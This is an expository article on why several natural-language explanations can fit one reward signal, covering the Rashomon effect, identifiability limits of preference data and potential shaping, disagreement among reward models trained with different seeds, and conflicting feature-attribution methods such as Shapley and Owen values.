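# Non-uniqueness of natural-language explanations for a reward signal

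## How several explanations can fit one reward signal

A reward signal is the set of scores or preferences used in training to indicate which of an AI system's outputs are better. People who build or inspect such systems often want to describe what the signal rewards, such as accuracy, politeness or length. A description is non-unique when other descriptions fit the same signal about as well. This happens often, and it matters because descriptions that fit equally well can lead to different predictions about outputs that haven't been scored yet.

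### Preference pairs, reward models and policies

For large language models, the reward signal usually starts with comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The two responses and the label together make a preference pair. Developers collect thousands of pairs and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. The usual training formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

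P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. In the last step, developers train the policy, the system that writes the responses, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Any pattern in the labels can pass into the policy by this route, whether or not anyone intended it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct responses over truthful ones. An auditor would like to catch such patterns before training, but they are hard to see in either the preference data or the reward model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues,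 2026) points out that a preference pair contains a choice without the reason for it, and a reward model consists of parameters that nobody can read directly. Going through the pairs by hand is rarely feasible either. One public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, contains 33,000 of them.

A sentence such as "annotators prefer longer responses" is short enough to check and dispute, and a developer can act on it, for instance by adding comparison pairs in which the shorter response wins. But if annotators actually preferred lists, and longer responses just tended to contain them, the added pairs would correct for the wrong property.

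### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew this difficulty long before reward models existed. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) observed that many different equations can often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman's three example equations use fourteen different variables between them, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, so each equation would give a reader a different idea of which variables matter.

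More flexible models behaved the same way in Breiman's experiments. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times on one simple dataset, with different random starting weights each time, produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Later authors gave the collection of good models a definition. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write the Rashomon set as

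R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss (a number for how badly f fits), f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the tolerance. At ε = 0, only models that tie exactly with f* qualify. Analysts usually allow a larger tolerance because the best model on the training data may not be the best on new data, so a tiny difference in training error is a poor reason to exclude a model (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*). Marx, Calmon and Ustun suggest setting the tolerance from the uncertainty in the estimated accuracy, for example with a confidence interval. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and widened the definition to several measures of performance, each with its own threshold. The size of a Rashomon set therefore depends on the analyst's choices.

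The same definition applies to explanations in words, with F as a class of sentences or short lists of sentences. The auditor uses each explanation to predict the preference labels and measures its fit as the share of labels predicted correctly. The Rashomon set contains every explanation whose fit is within the tolerance of the best one's.

The ability to list every member of the set does not carry over. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that researchers can now enumerate or represent the whole set for some classes of model, including decision trees. Nobody can do this for English sentences, so an auditor sees only the members that some search happened to find. Marx and colleagues measured how much a partial search can miss, using data on whether criminal defendants were arrested again. They first did an exact search covering all linear classifiers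 within one percentage point of the best. For 44% of the people, at least one of these classifiers contradicted the best one. When they used a looser search through 1,100 regression models, the figure was 10%. So a handful of explanations that agree is weak evidence that no others exist.

Preference data probably make for large Rashomon sets because they are noisy, meaning that the same input can come with different labels. Rudin explains that noise hurts performance on new data and pushes analysts towards simpler models, a larger fraction of which perform about equally well. Predicting which of two answers a stranger will like better is surely noisy in this sense, unlike deciding whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin also concludes that where many good models exist, some of them are likely to be simple. This is encouraging for an auditor, since a short sentence may well fit about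 as closely as a more elaborate explanation. But a good fit doesn't single out that sentence, because many other explanations fit about equally well.

### Three sources of multiplicity

A reward signal can have several explanations because different reward functions can fit the same data, different networks can compute the same function, and different words can describe the same function.

Many reward functions fit the same data, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) states that limited preference data cannot separate the true one from incorrect alternatives. Part of this ambiguity arises because the training formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt therefore changes no prediction and does no harm. Ambiguity about kinds of response that are rare in the data is more serious, because a policy may later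 produce them.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten scoring heads, built on one shared network, learned from the same preference data and then scored the same preferred responses. The variance across the ten ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged above 4, a typical spread of about two points or more. Some of that spread may be harmless, since each head can have its own zero point. Comparing the score gaps between paired responses would have been a cleaner test.

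More data can narrow the choice of explanations. Working with five public datasets unrelated to reward models, Poiret and colleagues found that explanations of equally good models varied widely below 128 samples and converged as the number of samples grew. But if two properties always occur together in the data, more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

Different internal mechanisms can also compute the same function. For example, suppose a reward model adds two points to any response containing a list. One network might do this with a single feature for lists, while another might have separate features for bulleted and numbered lists and add the two points when either is active. Both networks give every response the same score, but an auditor who examines their internals will describe them differently.

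Real networks seldom match that exactly, and the literature mostly concerns networks with equal performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, because another training run could have produced an equally valid model with different internals. It also cites a finding that models of nearly identical accuracy can give the same feature opposite signs, so that the feature counts for an output in one model and against it in the other. An explanation may therefore be entirely correct about one network, but a developer who retrains that network can't assume the explanation still holds.

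The third source is language, since many sentences can describe the same function. "Prefers the longer response" and "penalises brevity" are worded differently but make nearly the same predictions. Findeis and colleagues tested written principles on several datasets, and two of those principles are probably an example of this. On Chatbot Arena data, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched 57.1% of the labels where it applied, and one favouring "more concise and structured" responses matched 42.9%. The two figures add up to 100%, and on the other two datasets the sums are within half a point of that. These totals don't prove that the principles disagree on every pair of responses, but an auditor who reported them as separate findings would probably be counting the same finding twice.

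### A worked example: length and lists

Suppose an auditor has 100 preference pairs. In 90 of them, the longer response also contains a list, and that response wins 72 times. In the other 10, one response is longer and the other contains a list, and each type wins 5 times. The auditor considers two explanations, "prefers longer" and "prefers lists".

| Pairs | Number | "Prefers longer" correct | "Prefers lists" correct |
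|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response has the list | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| The shorter response has the list | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All pairs | 100 | 77 | 77 |

Both explanations score 77%, so both belong to the Rashomon set even at zero tolerance if no other explanation scores higher. Another explanation, "rewards length and lists equally", gives the same predictions on the 90 pairs. It doesn't favor either response in the other 10, where random guesses will be right five times on average, so its expected score is also 77%.

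A finer measure of fit, based on probabilities, can distinguish some of these explanations. Longer responses won 80% of the 90 pairs. If length alone were responsible, they should also win about eight of the 10 conflicting pairs, and the probability of an even split would be below 3%. If both properties counted equally, that probability would be about 25%. The mixed explanation therefore fits better on this measure, while "prefers longer" and "prefers lists" fit equally well. Ten pairs are too few to decide between the explanations, but the calculation shows how the choice of measure, which Ganesh and colleagues build into their definition, affects which explanations are kept.

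The two simple explanations would still look interchangeable on more data of the same kind, since they differ on only one pair in ten. But suppose a policy learns to write long, unbroken prose, and the auditor compares it with a policy that writes short lists. The two explanations would then give opposite predictions on every comparison. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a similar gap from research on reward models, where high accuracy on familiar kinds of preference data does not guarantee good behaviour in the policy trained afterwards.

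Experiments on other systems support this. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a study of image classifiers, language models and medical systems. D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained several versions of each model, which usually differed only in their random starting weights. They checked that all versions did about equally well on the ordinary test set, then ran stress tests, such as pixelating the images or changing the gender of the pronouns. The versions' performance varied much more on the stress tests, sometimes by a factor of ten.

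Real preference data are messier than the example. Findeis and colleagues had a language model apply both kinds of principle to more than 13,000 pairs, most of them from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,396 people of varied backgrounds. The principle favouring overly lengthy responses applied to about 97% of the pairs in these two datasets and correctly predicted the preferred response 57–58% of the time. The principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 45.5% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 17.7% of the PRISM pairs, but its predictions were correct for 62.3% and 71.6% of those. Lists look like the stronger influence where they occur. However, the totals don't show how often the response with the list was also the longer one, so length may explain some of the list principle's accuracy.

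### How far two accurate explanations can disagree

The example has a general form. Let two rules have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on the same binary labels, and take any pair on which they disagree. The label has only two possible values, so one rule is right and the other is wrong. Each disagreement thus uses up one error, and the two rules have only (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) errors between them, as a share of all pairs. Hence

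disagreement ≤ (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂)

The exact rate at which two rules disagree is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share of pairs that both get wrong. In the length-and-lists example, each rule is wrong on 23% of pairs, so the ceiling is 46%. Both fail on the 18% of pairs where the longer response had the list and still lost. Subtracting 36% from 46% gives the 10% disagreement already counted. Marx and colleagues prove the ceiling for a best classifier and any competitor within the tolerance. They also give a case that reaches it, in which four classifiers each get 75 of 100 points right and any two of them disagree on 50.

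Two explanations that are each 66% accurate could in principle contradict each other on up to 34% + 34% = 68% of pairs. This level of accuracy is realistic. Clifford and colleagues obtained two constitutions (short lists of written principles) that differ substantially in content and reproduce 65.7% and 66.0% of the labels on one PRISM test set.

Two explanations may disagree far less than the bound allows. In the data on repeat arrests, the best classifier was wrong on 32.7% of people, so a competitor within one percentage point of its accuracy could differ from it on up to about 66%, but the most disagreement Marx and colleagues found was 17%. Still, an auditor who knows only that two explanations each score 66% cannot tell whether they disagree on no pairs or on 68% of them. Even at 95% accuracy each, they could differ on one pair in ten. It is better to count the disagreements directly,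 which takes little work once both sets of predictions are available. The bound also applies only to the pairs used to measure the accuracies, so it does not limit disagreement over new kinds of response.

### Paraphrases and rival explanations

Two explanations are not a problem if they predict the same winner for every input that matters to the auditor. They are then paraphrases, and the auditor can keep the clearer one. Rival explanations fit the available data about equally well but predict different scores for some inputs. Because rivals make different factual claims, the auditor can't choose between them by their wording.

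Two explanations can agree on all the available data and still differ in meaning. If the longer response had contained the list in all 100 pairs, "prefers longer" and "prefers lists" would have fit the labels equally well, but a single pair with the list in the shorter response could distinguish them. Explanations with similar wording can also differ in meaning. "Prefers more detail" sounds close to "prefers longer", but padding a response with repetition makes it longer without adding detail. Findeis and colleagues use a language model to propose principles, then keep those that best reproduce the labels. Before this selection, they group candidates with similar wording and retain one from each group. This is a reasonable way to remove repeats, but it may also discard an explanation that differs in meaning from the one retained.

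The same paper lists the Rashomon effect as a limitation of its own explanations. A well-performing constitution is "rarely unique", and a principle that fits the labels may have played no part in the annotators' decisions. A constitution without harmful principles also doesn't show that the data are free of harmful biases, since the search may have missed them. The paper defends a narrower use of constitutions, as warnings. If a harmful principle fits the data well, the data at least permit that reading, and a reward model trained on them may adopt it. One fitting explanation is enough to support such a warning, but an auditor who wants to establish what the signal actually rewards has to rule out the other explanations that fit.

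## Deciding what is being explained: labels, reward model or underlying reward

An auditor who reports that "the signal rewards longer responses" could be talking about the labels in a dataset, the scores of a reward model, or the reward that annotators had in mind when they chose. The statement may be true of one and false of another. Annotators who care only about accuracy will produce labels that favour length if the accurate answers in the dataset happen to be long, and a reward model trained on those labels might pick up lists instead. An audit therefore has to name its object before it starts, because each object is ambiguous in a different way. (The trained policy is a further possible object, with ambiguities that come from its own training.)

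### The labels

Labels are the easiest object to specify. The dataset is finite, so anyone can check a claim such as "the longer response won 72% of the time" by counting. Explanations become ambiguous when the auditor wants to know what the labels reflect.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on human comparisons, relies on the assumptions that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that pooling many annotators recovers a true signal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that these assumptions hold only to varying degrees. Some labels come from stable preferences, some from weak preferences that shift with the context, and some from people who had no preference but had to choose anyway. The paper adds that researchers don't yet have tools for telling these cases apart. An annotator with no opinion who picks the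 longer answer out of habit produces the same label as one who values detail, so it can be true that annotators chose longer responses even if they don't value length.

Pooling labels from different people also hides how their preferences differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot recover the mix of preferences in a varied group of annotators, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, suppose half the annotators in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible orders are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so the pooled labels look the same. Rankings of all three responses would distinguish the populations, because B would come in the middle every time in the first but only a third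 of the time in the second.

An auditor who saw only the pooled pairs might report that annotators are indifferent between A and C, which would be false of every annotator in either population. Records of who gave which label would help, because in the divided population anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C.

### The reward behind the labels

The underlying reward that many audits try to explain, the one that supposedly produced the labels, may not exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

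Where a reward does exist, comparisons still leave part of it open. The usual training formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the gap between two scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B), where x is the prompt. Adding to every score a number C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves that gap as it was:

(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every predicted probability therefore stays the same. C can be any function of the prompt, and no amount of comparison data will reveal it. C also doesn't affect which response the policy should choose, because it changes the reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount.

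If a reward model gives answers about cooking five points on average and answers about law one point, C(x) could account for the whole gap, so we can't conclude that the signal favours cooking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that pairwise comparisons identify only those aspects of a reward that affect differences between responses. A property that both responses share, such as the topic or language of the prompt, cancels out. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that two items are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for saying whether a good poem should outscore a good program.

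Developers can set the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to (r(x, A) + r(x, B))², which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero. They wanted to combine scores from several reward models, and a median or minimum means little if every model has its own zero point. The penalty makes scores easier to compare but adds no information about what annotators value.

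The scale of the scores does affect the predictions. Doubling every score turns a two-point lead into a four-point lead and raises the predicted chance of winning from 88% to 98%. Repeated comparisons of the same pair could distinguish the original scores from the doubled ones, provided that annotators make mistakes at the rate the formula assumes. An auditor who looks only at which response won cannot distinguish them.

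### Potential shaping

Further ambiguity appears when a reward builds up over several steps, as for a robot, a game-playing agent or an assistant carrying out a long task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that move between states and collect a reward at each step. The agent's return is the sum of those rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ. A reward function is partially identifiable if other functions would fit even unlimited data equally well, and the paper identifies those functions for each kind of data.

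One important family comes from potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent starts in A. The old reward is 1 for any step that ends in B and 0 for any step that ends in A. In this example, γ is 0.5, Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is 2.

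| Step | Old reward | Calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 | 2 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 | −2 |

The old reward gives one point for every step that ends in B. The new one gives two points for entering B, takes two away for leaving, and gives nothing for staying. The two rewards give equal returns in the following cases, even though their descriptions sound like different goals. An agent that goes to B and stays gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under the old reward and 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 2 under the new one. An agent that goes to B, comes straight back and remains in A gets 1 under the old reward and 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 under the new one.

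The same holds for every complete path, because each potential added at one step cancels at the next. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and here it is zero. Comparisons of complete paths therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, and the same policy is best under both.

Shorter clips can distinguish the old rewards from the new ones. An annotator could compare one step of staying in B with one step of staying in A. The old rewards for these steps are 1 and 0, so the formula predicts that the annotator will choose the B clip 73% of the time. The new rewards are both 0, so it predicts an even split.

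The prompt constant C(x) is a special case of potential-based shaping. If the prompt is the starting state and the finished response is an end state, whose potential must be zero, shaping only subtracts a number that depends on the prompt. If each word is a step instead, and rewards for later words count as much as rewards for earlier ones, shaping can move reward from one part of a response to another without changing the total. Labels on whole responses therefore can't be used to tell which sentence earned the reward.

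### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues give results for many kinds of data, some of which appear below. In "noisy" comparisons, annotators make mistakes at the rate given by the training formula, so they make more mistakes when the choice is close.

| Data | What unlimited data of this kind leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
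| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of complete paths | As for noisy comparisons of complete paths, plus multiplication by any positive number, and possibly more |
| Behaviour of an agent that makes occasional mistakes | Any potential shaping; shifts of reward between an action's chance outcomes that keep the average the same |
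| Behaviour of an agent that makes no mistakes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons contain more information than error-free ones, which reveal only the order of the options. How often annotators make mistakes also shows how far apart the options are.

Skalse and colleagues call the leftover ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose annotators always prefer a good outcome to a fair one and a fair one to a poor one. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do 3, 2 and 0. An agent choosing between a certain fair outcome and a coin flip between good and poor, worth 1.5 on average, should take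 the coin flip under the first set of rewards and the fair outcome under the second.

Ambiguity about a reward can be harmless in one environment and a serious problem in another. If an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, a reward function that gives 1 point for either outcome has the same average as one that gives 12 for X and −10 for Y. An agent would behave the same way under both, so its behaviour would not help to distinguish them. If X then becomes 90% likely, the first still averages 1 point but the second averages 9.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, a reward inferred from behaviour could have any average. Comparisons are less ambiguous here because annotators see which outcome occurred, but they still don't determine the rewards for steps that were impossible during data collection and become possible later.

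The "same result" test is all or nothing, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object. If one reward function that fits the data gives a slightly different result, the test fails, even when the difference would cost almost nothing. They start from the feasible set, meaning all reward functions compatible with the data, and measure the damage as

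minimum over choices x of the maximum over feasible rewards r of L(r, x)

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. If the feasible rewards put the gap between two trajectories anywhere from 1 to 3 points, the safest estimate is 2 and the largest possible error is 1. Someone who only needs to know which trajectory is better faces no loss, since all the feasible rewards agree on that. An auditor could report a range of this kind, though computing it for a large language model would be much harder than for the small, fully specified problems in the paper.

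Explaining a reward requires knowing it more precisely than training on it does. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferred preferences can differ from an agent's true ones and still lead to good imitation. But someone who wants to understand the agent needs the true preferences. In the two-state example, a developer could train on either reward and get the same policy, but "being in B is valuable" and "arriving in B is valuable" are different claims about what the annotators want.

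All of these results also assume a correct model of how people choose. Real annotators rarely choose exactly as a model predicts, and a wrong model can lead an auditor to infer a reward that no annotator holds, even from a very large dataset.

### Reward models trained on the same data

A reward model is a definite function, so explaining one avoids many of these problems. But developers who repeat the training get a different function. Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with T5, an older family of language models. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

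The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest of the three sizes, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons of summaries and 69.2% on comparisons of chatbot replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But they often made different selections in best-of-16 selection, where a policy generates 16 responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

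That figure alone may overstate the disagreement, because the best of the 16 responses often have nearly equal scores. But reward models with a different pretraining seed also gave the selected responses significantly lower scores than the model that had selected them. Models with the same pretraining seed gave them higher scores than those with a different one, so comparing only reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model understates how much reward models can differ. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of the models, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak.

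Models that agreed could also be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all the models in a group shared, such as high scores for a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. An auditor could confirm the explanation "rewards helpful answers" for each model and still miss what its scores depended on.

Recent reward models show a milder version of the same pattern. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds varied by only about 0.011 in their overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, but by 0.072 on the part that tests subtle distinctions. Reward models with similar overall scores can therefore still disagree in ways that affect an explanation.

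### Zero points and scales

Raw scores can overstate how much reward models disagree, because each model may have its own zero point. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* therefore measured how much its ten reward heads varied in the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, as well as in the scores themselves. Any constant that a head adds to both scores cancels out of the gap. The gap also varied substantially across heads, so they differed by more than their zero points.

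The heads may still have differed mainly in scale. If three heads give one pair score gaps of 2, 3 and 4 points, the variance is 1, yet all three rank the pair in the same order. Only the win probabilities differ, at 88%, 95% and 98%. The paper reports no rescaling of the heads. Counting the pairs that two heads rank in opposite orders would have shown how much of the variance reflects conflicting preferences.

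The heads do differ, but their variance is a poor estimate of how much ten separately trained reward models would disagree. The paper describes the heads as independently trained reward models, but they all take their input from the same frozen network, and only 20,480 parameters were free to vary among the ten. Separate networks would probably differ more. On the other hand, the heads trained together for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variance may be left over from their random starting weights.

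Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten openly available reward models, nearly all among the top twenty on a public leaderboard. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. A token is a word or fragment of text, and the vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The search therefore covered every possible one-token reply.

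The models' average scores ranged from about −30 to about 17, and their variances from below 0.001 to about 12. We can infer little about values from those differences, because zero points and scales can vary so freely. The order of the tokens is more informative, since adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. The researchers measured agreement in order with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the models agreed to some extent, but the degree of agreement varied a good deal. In a separate test on several thousand things, people and concepts, the average tau between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way.

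The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens would suggest different explanations for different models. In one developer's reward model built on Google's Gemma language model, variations of "love" scored highest, while slurs and words for violence and cruelty scored lowest. In the same developer's model built on Meta's Llama, "freedom" scored highest, and most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code. An auditor might conclude that the first model penalizes harm and the second penalizes broken formatting. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, a bias that neither description would cover.

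One-word replies are unlike most of what a reward model sees in training, so the study mainly shows disagreement where the preference data offer little guidance. The ten models also differed in size, developer and training data, so it is hard to trace the source of any one difference. In a follow-up that removed most of these complications, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "family".

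The Llama-based models favoured agency and the Gemma-based models favoured communion, as the underlying language models did before preference training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. With around 100,000 pairs or more, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both. So "this dataset rewards communion" could be a description of Gemma rather than of the dataset. An auditor who has examined only one reward model should attribute the finding to that model, and repeat the analysis on another base model before attributing it to the preference data.

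### What remains open in a frozen reward model

Once a developer freezes a reward model, every prompt-response pair has a definite score, and the auditor can write new responses to test rival explanations without going back to annotators. The prompt constant C(x) also has a fixed value, but that value is an arbitrary result of training, so it is better to explain score differences between responses to the same prompt than raw scores.

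The description of that function is not settled. A short sentence only approximates a network with billions of parameters, so the Rashomon set can still hold many sentences, and which ones qualify depends on the responses that the auditor chooses to score. Even a function simple enough to describe exactly can have several descriptions. Take a frozen model whose scores depend only on length and lists:

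| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short response | 0 | 2 |
| Long response | 2 | 2 |

One auditor might write that the model gives two points to any response that is long or contains a list. Another might write that it gives two points for length and two for a list, then deducts two if both are present. The two descriptions agree on the score of every response, but the second may lead a developer to search the network for a penalty on long responses with lists, which may not exist. The scores also allow more than one answer about how many of such a response's two points come from its length.

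## Explaining by feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a score among the parts or properties of an input. An auditor could use it, for example, to find how many of a response's points come from its length and how many from its list. The auditor first chooses the features, which might be single words, whole sentences or properties such as length. The auditor then chooses a baseline response, or set of responses, to compare against, and a rule for dividing the difference in score among the features. Each choice can change the result, even for the same response and the same frozen reward model.

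### One point, three answers

Suppose a reward signal gives 1 point to any response that is both long and contains a list, and 0 to all others. An auditor wants to explain why a long response with a list earned its point, using a short response without a list as the baseline.

One rule adds a single property to the plain response. Adding either length or a list alone doesn't change the reward, so each property gets 0. Another rule removes a single property from the full response. Removing either one lowers the reward by one point, so each property gets 1. The attributions sum to 0 under the first rule and 2 under the second, although the rewards for the plain and full responses differ by only one point.

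Shapley values, from game theory, average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. They always add up to the difference being explained.

| Order | Length contributes | List contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Length, then list | 0 | 1 |
| List, then length | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The general formula, in a form close to the one that Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, use, gives feature k the value

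φₖ = (1/M) × Σ [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|)

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features other than k. v(S) is the score when the features in S take the response's values and all others take the baseline's. C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of these sets that are the same size as S. For length, M is 2 and S is either empty or contains only the list, so the value is ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0.5.

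Each answer is correct for a different question. An auditor can learn from the zeros that a policy would gain nothing by padding its plain responses. A developer can learn from the ones that this response would lose its point if either its length or its list were removed. The Shapley values are each property's share of the credit when the shares must add up to one point. They don't predict the effect of any edit, since no change to this reward's inputs moves the score by half a point.

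A different baseline changes the shares. If the baseline is a short response that already has a list, only length differs, so length gets credit for the whole point. Averaging over a set of baselines, half plain and half short with a list, gives length 0.75 and the list 0.25.

The explanation also depends on the choice of features. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies Shapley values to a language reward model, with tokens as the features. In its example, the method divides the reward of 2.1 for "I like apples" among three tokens. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for longer texts, because 20 tokens have more than a million subsets. The paper therefore uses Owen values, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length.

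It treats Owen and Shapley values as equivalent, but in general they aren't, because Owen values depend on how the tokens are grouped. If a text earned a point only when "I", "like" and "apples" were all present, each token's Shapley value would be a third. With "I like" as one group, the Owen values would be a half for "apples" and a quarter each for "I" and "like".

### When methods disagree about one model

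*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses four common methods to explain one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, counted the patient's body mass index against the prediction, while LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, counted it in favour. A gradient-based method, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, ranked a score for family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first.

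Such disagreements often arise because the methods calculate different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations of the same kind to how a method masks the features it leaves out and how it divides interactions. The point for being both long and listed is an interaction, and the adding and removing rules divide it differently.

The choice of masking method can change the attributions even when features don't interact. Suppose a reward pays 1 point for length alone, and the baseline responses are half long with lists and half short without. One method fills in missing features at random from the baseline set. It gives a long response with a list 0.5 for its length and 0 for its list, because the list never changes the score. Another method fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Since every baseline response with a list is also long,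 this method gives each property 0.25. The first result shows which properties the reward depends on, and the second shows which ones help predict it. A developer who confused the two might see the 0.25 for lists and try to correct a bias toward lists that doesn't exist.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share settings such as the baseline and the way of masking features. Its protocol starts by checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. For a reward model, that means checking whether each method explains one response's score or the difference between two responses' scores.

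Agreement between methods also varies from model to model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles, varying only the starting weights. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy and applied five attribution methods to each. For every network, they ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar.

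When similarity was measured by shared top features, Kendall's tau between two networks' rankings averaged 0.63 to 0.67, depending on the dataset, but these averages appear to leave out correlations that weren't statistically significant, which would make the rankings look more consistent than they were. An auditor who finds that two methods agree on one reward model can't assume they will agree on another.

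Even a single method can give different results for the same network, because many methods estimate their results from random samples. Müller and colleagues found that the default number of samples in a popular software library was too small for many of their networks. Repeating the calculation a few times would expose this problem.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model. They trained 1,224 models, covering 408 combinations of model type and settings, on each of three datasets on credit and insurance risk. They compared the best 3% of those models, and separately compared 100 models trained with the best combination and different random seeds. They calculated Shapley values for 1,000 applicants under every model, using the same random samples each time so that identical functions would produce identical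 explanations.

| Models compared | Different top three features | A feature in the top five changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, different seeds | 36–72% | 1–20% |
| Best 3% of all models | 60–84% | 20–63% |

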